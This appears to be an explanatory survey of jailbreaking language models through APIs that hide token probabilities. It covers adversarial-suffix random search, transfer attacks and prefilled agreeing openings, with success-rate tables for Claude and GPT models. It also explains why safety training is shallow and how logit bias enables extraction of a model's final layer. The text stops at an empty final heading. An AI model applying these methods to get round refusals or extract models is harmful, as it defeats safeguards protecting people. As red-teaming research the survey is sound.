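# Prefilling and transfer attacks on language models whose APIs hide token probabilities

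## What can a caller see and set in a language-model API?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run their best models on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send requests and receive replies. The company decides what a caller may put into a request and what the API returns. Some APIs return the probabilities the model used to generate a reply along with its text, while others return only the text.

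Providers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and people look for inputs that get round the refusals. Probabilities help them a great deal, because they show whether a failed attempt came close. Hiding the probabilities removes this help, but other attacks remain possible. In a prefilling attack, the caller writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In a transfer attack, the caller develops a prompt on a more accessible model (the surrogate) and then tries it on the target. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported a 100% success rate with these two attacks on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, none of which exposed probabilities.

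### Tokens and log-probabilities

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities at each step therefore depend on all the earlier tokens, including those the model produced.

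APIs that report these probabilities usually give them as log-probabilities, or logprobs. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines a logprob as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. A probability of 100% gives a logprob of 0, and any lower probability gives a negative number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a caller can get the logprob of a whole sentence by adding up the logprobs of its tokens.

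OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) asks GPT-4o mini to classify a news headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. For the first token of the reply, "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.39%. From the logprobs, a caller can tell that "Sports" was a distant second, which they couldn't learn from the text of the answer alone. The caller can also reword the headline and see the probability of "Sports" change even when the answer stays the same. Developers use logprobs to route uncertain classifications to a person or to decide when an autocomplete suggestion is worth showing.

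Callers can also adjust how the system picks tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, lists a temperature between 0 and 2, where higher values make the choice more random, and a "logit bias" that raises or lowers the scores of tokens the caller specifies before the system picks one. Extreme bias values ban a token or force its selection. Support for these settings varies by model. Anthropic is stricter. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running software written for OpenAI's API on Claude, the service ignores logit bias, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1.

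### How a conversation becomes one text

A language model handles a chat by continuing a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, describes how a chat is converted into that sequence. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role. System messages carry standing instructions (OpenAI calls these developer messages on its newer models), user messages come from the person asking, and assistant messages are the model's replies. A template then joins the messages into one text, with special tokens to mark where turns begin and end. These tokens differ even between two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, and a model performs much worse with the wrong set.

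After the last user message, the template normally adds a marker that opens an assistant turn. The model writes what follows and stops when it produces an end marker. If the opening marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

If the last message in the list is an unfinished assistant message, the software leaves out the end marker, so the text stops in the middle of the assistant's turn and the model continues it. Nothing in the token sequence indicates that someone else wrote the opening words. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, followed by an assistant message that ends just after an opening bracket, so that the model only has to supply the letter. Anthropic calls this prefill and has since withdrawn it from some of its models, which return an error when a request ends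 with an assistant message.

The same API is stateless, so it keeps no memory between requests. With every new question, the caller resends the entire conversation, including the model's earlier replies. A caller can therefore invent a complete earlier reply and present it as the model's own, which is called a full-turn prefill or forged history. Text that the caller places at the start of the current reply is a partial-turn prefill, and "prefill" without a qualifier refers to this type.

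When a model reasons before it answers, the assistant turn has two parts, the reasoning and the answer. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning part before the model starts generating, so the model cannot add to its reasoning there. A developer can prefill the reasoning instead, and the model continues reasoning from those words. Anthropic offered prefill only with extended thinking switched off, according to its old guide to the feature.

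Engineers who run models also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, which can confuse anyone searching the literature. They mean the stage in which the model processes all the input tokens, before it generates the first new one. Every request goes through that stage, whether or not the caller has written any part of the reply.

### What developers used prefill for

Prefill began as a convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it warmly. Its commonest use was to fix a format. Programs often need a reply as JSON, a notation for structured data that begins with a curly bracket. Anthropic showed a request to extract the name, size, price and colour of a product from a description. Without prefill, Claude put a sentence of introduction before the data and an offer of further help after it, and a program that expects pure data will fail on both.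 With a single opening bracket as the prefill, Claude went straight to the data. (The reply did not repeat the bracket, so the program had to put it back.)

Developers also used prefill to keep a model in a role. In Anthropic's example, Claude was playing Sherlock Holmes. Fifty turns into the conversation, it was asked about the owner of a muddy shoe and answered as an AI assistant. When the developer set the role in the system prompt and began the reply with the character's name in brackets, Claude answered as Holmes. An earlier version of the guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, described the benefit more generally as steerability, meaning that a few prefilled words push the rest of the reply towards a topic or a way of behaving. Hugging Face likewise recommends prefill for getting a model to follow instructions more accurately when the developer knows how the reply should begin.

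Legitimate prefilling is hard to separate from the attack because both work by changing what the natural continuation is. Starting the reply with a bracket leads the model to continue with data, and starting it with a sentence of agreement leads the model to comply. Some legitimate uses now have a dedicated setting. For example, a caller of Claude's API can supply a JSON schema instead of writing part of the reply.

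### Refusals, jailbreaks and the counting of successes

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue nearly anything. Refusal training comes next, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as a phase of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that guides the model towards responses people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful requests. It makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and those that open a helpful answer very unlikely. A helpful answer remains possible, however, and the probabilities still depend on the rest of the text.

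A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues frame jailbreaking as a search problem. Given a harmful request R, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that a judge returns "yes" when shown R and the model's reply to P. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. Because it compares the reply with R, an answer to some harmless question does not count.

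The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the judge says the attack worked. It sounds simpler than it is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the common version counts a request as a success if any one of up to K replies passes the judge, so the result is a share of requests and depends heavily on K. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

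1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the same attack succeeds 1% of the time with one try and about 60% of the time with 90 tries. The formula is only an illustration, because in real attacks later tries often build on earlier failures, and some requests are harder than others. But it shows why success rates can't be compared when the number of tries differs. Small test sets also make the rates coarser. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 requests, so each one changed their rate by two percentage points.

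The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies, with independent errors, an attack that never worked would show a success rate near 60% after 90 tries at each request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this as a form of judge-hacking, in which an attack gains by generating many candidates and collecting false positives, and warns that an apparently stronger attack may only be better at exploiting its judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only replies that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10, and also read the replies themselves. They still found multiple false positives on Claude 2.1, for which they reported a 100% success rate.

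Judges also miss real jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers who were not specialists in the subjects concerned labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand. Automated evaluators agreed with them on 89.0%, but missed 33% of the replies labelled as real jailbreaks in biology, against 11.4% in cybersecurity. False positives were rare, at most 4.6% for any model, so success rates from this setup are probably too low. The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, two recent judge models gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two target models.

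Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any success rate reported without the set of requests, the number of tries and the judge used.

### Levels of access

How an attacker searches depends on what the system returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The attacker can then compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a chosen output and so suggest which tokens to change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known method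 of this kind, still takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to find one short string to add to a request. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work on the text itself, so more access does not guarantee a better attack.

In the next setting, the attacker has no weights but receives the model's output scores with each reply. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this gray-box access, while Nasr and colleagues call it black-box access with logits. Commercial APIs have tended to return only some of the scores (OpenAI's 2023 recipe allowed at most the five most likely tokens at each position), but even these can be enough to guide an attack. Suppose rewording the prompt raises the probability of a compliant first word from 0.01% to 0.1%. The model will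 almost certainly refuse both times. But if the API lists that word, the attacker sees its logprob rise from about −9.2 to −6.9, keeps the change and tries another.

An attacker who can see only the text gets two refusals and learns almost nothing from them. At a probability of 0.1%, the compliant word would appear about once in a thousand replies, so telling the two wordings apart by sampling would take thousands of queries. Hiding logprobs therefore removes an efficient way to compare the wordings.

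In 2024, access to logprobs still depended on the company. Andriushchenko and colleagues could get them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but could get only text from Claude. Text-only access has spread since then. Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts a request for logprobs, ignores it and returns an empty field. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers should remove logprob settings unless they turn reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so in effect neither model offers logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so the restriction need not apply to them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether their absence was a bug, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them. A user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex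 API?*, quotes the error message that such a request now produces.

These levels describe what an attacker can read, which is separate from what an attacker can write. The Claude API of 2024 exposed about as little as an API can, yet it let any caller write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that this made step-by-step optimisation unnecessary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also prefill, because they control the template. Published evaluations do not always include prefilling. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, allows black-box attackers to adapt their prompts and use surrogate models but excludes prefilling as an external manipulation.

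## Does hiding token probabilities stop jailbreaks?

Hiding token probabilities did not stop jailbreaks of the leading models of 2024, though it made some of them much harder to attack. Most of the evidence comes from a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They ran the same 50 harmful requests against models that exposed log-probabilities and models that did not. The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection for testing refusals, and an attack counted as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's systems.

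### Random search on a log-probability

Every attack on the GPT models started from a hand-written prompt that wrapped the harmful request in a set of rules about how to answer. The researchers tuned the rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They adapted the prompt for some of the other models, but used the same version for all 50 requests to a given model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone had a 100% success rate, so hiding probabilities would have made no difference.

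When the prompt alone failed, the researchers added an adversarial suffix, a string of about 25 tokens at the end of the request, and improved it by random search. At each step, the attacker changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix, sends the new version, and reads the logprob of an agreeing word, such as "Sure", as the first token of the reply. The attacker keeps the change only if the logprob has risen. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 steps and up to ten fresh starts. The method needs no gradients, so it works through an API.

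The search uses an agreeing first word as a proxy for compliance with the attacker's request. With very long suffixes of around 60 tokens, it could still make the model open with agreement, but the model often then answered an unrelated request, and the judge rejected the reply.

It helped a lot to start the search for a harder request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, which the researchers call self-transfer. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prompt alone never worked, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 steps on the open models for which the researchers plotted the search.

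OpenAI's models were also vulnerable to the same method. On GPT-4 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and search with self-transfer raised this to 96%. GPT-4o refused all 50 requests under the standard prompt, and adding search hardly helped. A custom prompt succeeded on 72%, and search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. The researchers had refined the custom prompt by hand on one example while watching the logprobs, so the 72% also depended partly on access to the probabilities.

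OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but this was a minor obstacle because the prompt could usually bring the agreeing word into that list. Noise was a bigger problem, because the logprobs varied even when the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. A small rise in the agreeing word's logprob could therefore be chance, and the search might keep a change to the prompt that didn't help.

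The 28% result came from a fixed prompt and the 96% result from a long guided search, so the difference doesn't measure the value of seeing probabilities alone. A persistent attacker who saw only text would probably have done better than 28%. Two earlier methods in which one language model rewrites prompts for another had reached 33% and 36% on GPT-4 Turbo, though with a different set of requests and a different judge, so the comparison is only rough.

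### The results on Claude

Anthropic's API returned only text, not token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on Claude and tried two other attacks instead. In the transfer attack, they sent Claude the hand-written prompt with a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4. In the prefilling attack, they began Claude's reply with a sentence of agreement.

With up to 100 tries per request, transfer attacks had a success rate of 100% on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Prefilling had a 100% success rate on every Claude model in the study, though the judge made errors on Claude 2.1.

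These totals reflect several components at once, but the study's appendix reports enough combinations to separate their effects. The table below compares those combinations. GPT-4 judged all the results, and the figures are for a single attempt unless the heading says otherwise. Where the hand-written prompt is used, its rules are in the system message.

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and suffix | Prompt and suffix, up to 100 tries | Prompt and prefix | Prefix only |
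|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% | 82% | 72% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 92% | 30% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% | 96% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 36% |

The transferred suffix contributed almost nothing to the 100% success rate for transfer to Claude 2.0. In a single try, the prompt succeeded on 92% of requests without the suffix and 90% with it, a difference of one request. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system message mattered far more, raising the single-try rate without a suffix from 6% to 92%. On Claude Instant 1.2, the suffix seems to have lowered the success rate.

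On the newer models, the suffix raised the attack success rate from 0% to 68% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 70% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and doubled it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are evidence against hiding probabilities as a defence, because the attackers found the suffix using token probabilities from OpenAI's API, in a search that nobody could have run on Claude itself.

The prefix was more effective than the suffix. On Claude 3 Opus, where the suffix had failed completely, adding the prefix raised the prompt's success rate from 0% to 76% in a single try. Without the hand-written rules, the prefix still succeeded on 16% to 72% of requests in one try and 54% to 98% in ten. Combining the prompt and the prefix usually worked much better than using either alone. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the prompt alone succeeded on 2% of requests, the prefix alone on 34%, and the two together on 98%.

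Small differences in the table mean little, because the study reports both 96% and 100% for Claude 3 Haiku with the prompt and the prefix.

The results for Claude 2.1 need more caution. With GPT-4 as the judge, prefilling with the prompt succeeded on 14% of requests in one try, 64% in ten and 100% in a hundred. But in some of the replies that GPT-4 scored 10, Claude had only agreed to help and copied out the numbered steps of the prompt's answer template without filling them in. A simpler rule-based judge also passed these replies. The researchers gave no corrected rate, so the 100% is best read as an upper limit.

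### What repeated tries can do

A restart here means sending the same prompt again. The model samples its tokens at random, so the reply may differ. Restarting requires no feedback from earlier attempts and no token probabilities.

If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, after ten tries and 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, after a hundred. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 therefore gives little protection against someone who can ask a hundred times and recognise a good answer.

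Restarts succeeded less often than this formula predicts, because some requests are harder than others. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent Claude 2.0 the transferred suffix with the whole prompt in the user's message, they succeeded on 2% of requests in one try. If tries were independent, that rate would have risen to 18% after ten tries and 87% after a hundred, but it rose to only 12% and 48%. With the same layout, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 78% after one try, still 78% after ten and only 82% after a hundred. Presumably nearly all the requests that could succeed did so on the first try, and the rest hardly ever would.

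Restarts also don't help an attack whose chance of success is close to zero. The transfer attack on Claude 3 Opus failed on all 50 requests with 100 tries each, a total of 5,000 replies. If each reply had the same independent chance of success, that chance was very likely below 0.06%.

Random search could use thousands of steps on one request, while prefilling succeeded on most Claude models within ten replies. So an attacker who can prefill replies but sees only text could do less work than one who sees logprobs but can't prefill. If Anthropic had hidden probabilities and also refused prefills in 2024, the attacks in this study would have scored 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, but still at least 96% on Claude 2.0 and the other Claude 3 and 3.5 models tested.

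None of this isolates the effect of hiding probabilities, because the GPT and Claude models also differed in their training. A proper test would attack one model through two versions of the API, one with logprobs and one without, using the same number of queries for each.

### A precedent in image classification

Something similar had happened in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard attacks use the model's gradients to find these changes. Some defences made the gradients useless, so these attacks failed and the defences looked strong.

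Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on unusable gradients. Depending on the defence, the gradient did not exist or was wrong, changed at random from one run to the next, or became too small or too large to use. The researchers found that attackers could get round such defences.

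The general term for this effect is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that a masked model often remains vulnerable to attacks that need no gradients. Transfer attacks can also be used to test for masking. An attacker with full access to a model should do better than one who uses examples made on another model. If the transferred examples work better, the direct attack probably failed because it lacked a usable gradient. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) includes this comparison among its checks.

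The results on Claude 3 Sonnet fit the pattern well, since direct search was impossible but a suffix from another model still worked. The random variation in GPT-4 Turbo's logprobs also resembles the defences with random gradients, because it slowed the search without making the model more likely to refuse.

But the comparison has limits. The image defences claimed to protect models from attackers who had the weights, so an unusable gradient was a flaw in the evaluation. An API that withholds logprobs does keep information from outsiders, who then need extra queries or another method. The transferred suffix also failed on Claude 3 Opus, so something other than missing logprobs stopped at least that attack. As with the image defences, though, if an attack needs logprobs that the API does not supply, its failure is no evidence that the model would refuse under a different attack.

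### Why providers restrict probabilities

The best-documented reason for restricting probabilities is to protect parts of the model that companies treat as trade secrets, and it has little to do with refusals. Two teams showed in March 2024 that probabilities can reveal these parts.

Both relied on the model's last step. By then the network has reduced all the text so far to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. A matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns that list into a score for every token:

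z = W g

The model then converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. In a model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, h might be 4,096. Each set of scores is a list of 100,000 numbers, but the lists can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. In a toy model with three tokens and an h of 1, every possible set of scores would lie on one line in three-dimensional space.

A caller can use this to measure h, which gives a rough idea of the model's size. They send many different prompts and collect the full list of scores for each. Once they have h independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those, so counting the independent lists gives h. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with an h of 2,048, and got 2,047. The caller can also use the same lists to recover the matrix W, except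 for a linear transformation that they cannot determine.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores, and OpenAI's gave the logprobs of only five tokens at a time. The logit bias setting made up for this. The caller picks the likeliest token, R, as a reference and adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five. If y is a reported logprob, the true difference in score between token i and the reference is

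z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query gives four scores, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 to $800, depending on the version. OpenAI confirmed the size and asked them not to publish it.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was too high, because errors in the data could only inflate the count. They guessed 4,096, since hidden sizes are usually powers of two. Known models with that hidden size have around 7 billion parameters, though GPT-3.5 Turbo could have had many more if it used only part of its network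 for each token.

The harm from this is debatable. Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer. Finlayson's team thought the access did more good than harm, because customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them. But they also mention two uses of full probabilities that a provider might dislike: training a copy of the model and reconstructing a hidden prompt.

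### The change to logit bias

Carlini's team notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to the blog post that accompanied *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined logprobs with logit bias, which made extracting part of a model more expensive but still possible.

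OpenAI's customers noticed the change quickly. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum, a user found that the bias still affected which tokens the system picked but no longer changed the reported logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user dated the change to about 4 March and added that the API now listed the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

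The change also broke two jailbreak methods because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues explain, both had used logit bias together with logprobs to guide their search. Random search still worked because it uses the prompt, not logit bias, to bring the agreeing word into the list. It reached 100% on the GPT-4o version dated 13 May 2024, more than two months after the change. The longer list probably made random search easier, since an unlikely word has a better chance of appearing among 20 tokens than among five.

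Extraction and jailbreaking depend on different API settings, and for extraction the important one is logit bias. Carlini's team could recover scores without logprobs by adjusting the biases and observing which token came out. This took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the best method that used logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 with an older method that used none. They concluded that removing logprobs would not, in theory, prevent extraction, but that removing logit bias would, because there was no known way to recover full probabilities without it. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable to these attacks.

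Random search on a suffix needs logprobs but not logit bias, the reverse of what is needed to steal a model's final layer. A provider worried only about that theft could have removed logit bias and kept logprobs. In 2024, at least, OpenAI weakened logit bias and reported more logprobs, which is roughly the opposite of what would have hindered jailbreakers.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities in late 2026

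Since then, the largest providers have mostly stopped returning logprobs from their newest models. In *Using GPT-6.2*, its guide to the latest models, OpenAI tells developers to leave out the logprob and temperature settings for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It also tells developers who ran an older model with reasoning off to use the "low" setting, so turning off reasoning does not bring the logprobs back.

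OpenAI's API reference still lists logprobs, with up to 20 alternatives per token, for the models that support them. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs. Neither the message nor the GPT-6.2 guide gives a reason for the restriction.

Google announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, and promoted them as a way to see why the model had chosen one word over another. The Gemini 3 models later stopped returning them. J_Kvt, whose requests had worked until that day, reported the error in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. The reply described the change as "WAI" ("working as intended") and gave no reason. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs at that point.

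The evidence about Google comes from forum posts, which are weaker sources than documentation, and the reply covers only the 3.X models. It is consistent with *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, in which another user, a developer moving to Google's newer interface, found no fields for requesting logprobs.

Anthropic does not return logprobs either. Callers of the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore see the reply but not the token probabilities, roughly the same position Andriushchenko's team was in with Claude in 2024. Open-weight models still expose these probabilities, so an attacker can run random search on one of them and try the resulting suffix on a closed model.

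## Why does writing the start of a reply weaken a refusal?

Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and a prefill replaces those words with the caller's own. A model that would very likely refuse if it wrote its own opening may therefore fail to refuse after a prefill. Researchers have measured this effect in open-weight models, and a study from July 2026 traced part of the mechanism inside small ones. There is less evidence on the largest models, and the results are more mixed.

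### Generating from a forced opening

A model writes its reply y to a request x one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The bar means "given". If the caller supplies an opening s, the model generates only what follows it:

P(y | x, s) = P(y₁ | x, s) × P(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × …

The probability of s itself appears nowhere in the second formula. It makes no difference how unlikely the model was to write those words.

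Suppose a model opens its reply to one harmful request with agreement 2% of the time, gives the harmful answer 80% of the time after that opening, and never gives it after any other. Without a prefill, it complies 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of the time. If the caller writes the agreement, every reply opens that way, so the model complies 80% of the time. An attacker who couldn't prefill would need about 100 independent tries to have the same chance of at least one success.

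More training of the same kind might not help against prefilling. If it cut the 2% to 0.02%, the model would comply with the bare request only 0.016% of the time, and an ordinary safety test would show a hundredfold improvement. With the prefill, the model would still comply 80% of the time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0 and the rest, given that token, has probability 1, so the model gives the answer only if someone else writes its first token.

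The 80% can't be estimated from a model's ordinary replies to a mixed set of requests, because the requests it agrees to without a prefill are probably the milder ones. A prefill forces the same opening onto its replies to the rest as well.

### How deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues tested how closely real models resemble the extreme case by comparing two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models that Meta and Google built them from. A base model has learned only to continue text, so the differences show what the later training changed.

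The researchers took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed each answer to both versions of a model, token by token, and compared the probabilities that the two gave for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P_chat(v) × log [ P_chat(v) / P_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is 0 when the two versions assign the same probability to every token. If the chat model gives a refusing word a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 1%, with all other tokens grouped together, D is about 3.8 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 52% and 50%, D is below 0.001.

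For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

Some of that fall could be due to grammar, which often leaves few plausible next words halfway through a sentence, so any two models would tend to agree. But when the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, the divergence at later tokens rose a lot. The low values were therefore a result of how the model had been trained.

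The shallow pattern also appears in the models' replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock refusals, and the Gemma model began 96.7% with a single one. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' replies with an apology and a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Neither base model had any safety training, so they had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help.

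With harmful openings, the researchers could vary the length. They prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let it continue, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Prefilled tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the model gave no harmful replies. Prefilling five tokens caused most of the increase in harmful replies, and going from 20 to 40 added almost nothing. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the replies did not count as harmful, so calling refusal "a few tokens deep" is a slight exaggeration.

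Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes a reply that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little to penalise later in the reply.

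The pattern extends beyond models from 2023 and 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a standard method averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale, while a method that presents the training examples in stages averaged 9.0. The standard method therefore still suppressed unsafe tokens deep in the reply, but much less than the staged method did.

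### Competing objectives

Shallow training explains why the refusal disappears, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model goes on to write the harmful answer when it could stop or change the subject. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation in *Jailbroken*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can construct a situation in which they conflict.

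In one example from Wei and colleagues, the user's message asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. They think the model complies because the phrase looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. They suggest that the model is then unlikely to refuse, because refusals seldom follow such a phrase in its pretraining text.

They tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests (about seven) when told to open with the agreeing phrase, 6% (two) when told to open with a plain greeting, and 3% (one) with no added instruction. So the content of the opening mattered, not just the fact that the user had dictated it, though these numbers are small.

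The same attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. But that attack asked the model to write the opening, and a model can decline such a request. A prefill puts the opening in the reply already, so the attacker only needs the model to continue from it.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix the problem. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors rewarded good replies but penalized the model for moving away from its base version, so safety always had to be traded against ordinary text prediction. This fits the measurements by Qi and colleagues rather well. If every departure from the base model is penalized, changing only a few opening tokens produces a refusal with little penalty. However, Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they called their confirmation indirect.

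In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the competition between continuing a reply and refusing inside two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the same agreeing phrase in two places. Llama never complied when the phrase came at the end of the user's message. When the phrase came just after the marker that ends the user's message, so that it began the reply, Llama complied with 16%, 26% or 58% of requests, depending on the test set. Since the wording didn't change, the difference came from whose turn the phrase was in.

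The team then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off some heads, which the researchers called safety heads, made the attack on Llama more successful, while switching off others, called continuation heads, made it less successful. On the first test set, the success rate rose from 16% to 34% with three safety heads off and fell to 11% with three continuation heads off. It barely changed with three random heads off.

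This is partly circular, because the team had sorted the heads by the effect of switching them off. Amplifying them is a better test. Multiplying the output of a single continuation head by five raised the success rate from 16% to 54%, and doing the same to three safety heads lowered it to about 4%. However, the replies were scored by a fixed rule applied to only their first 32 tokens, so a model that began to comply and then refused could have counted as a success.

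### Inside the prefill jailbreak

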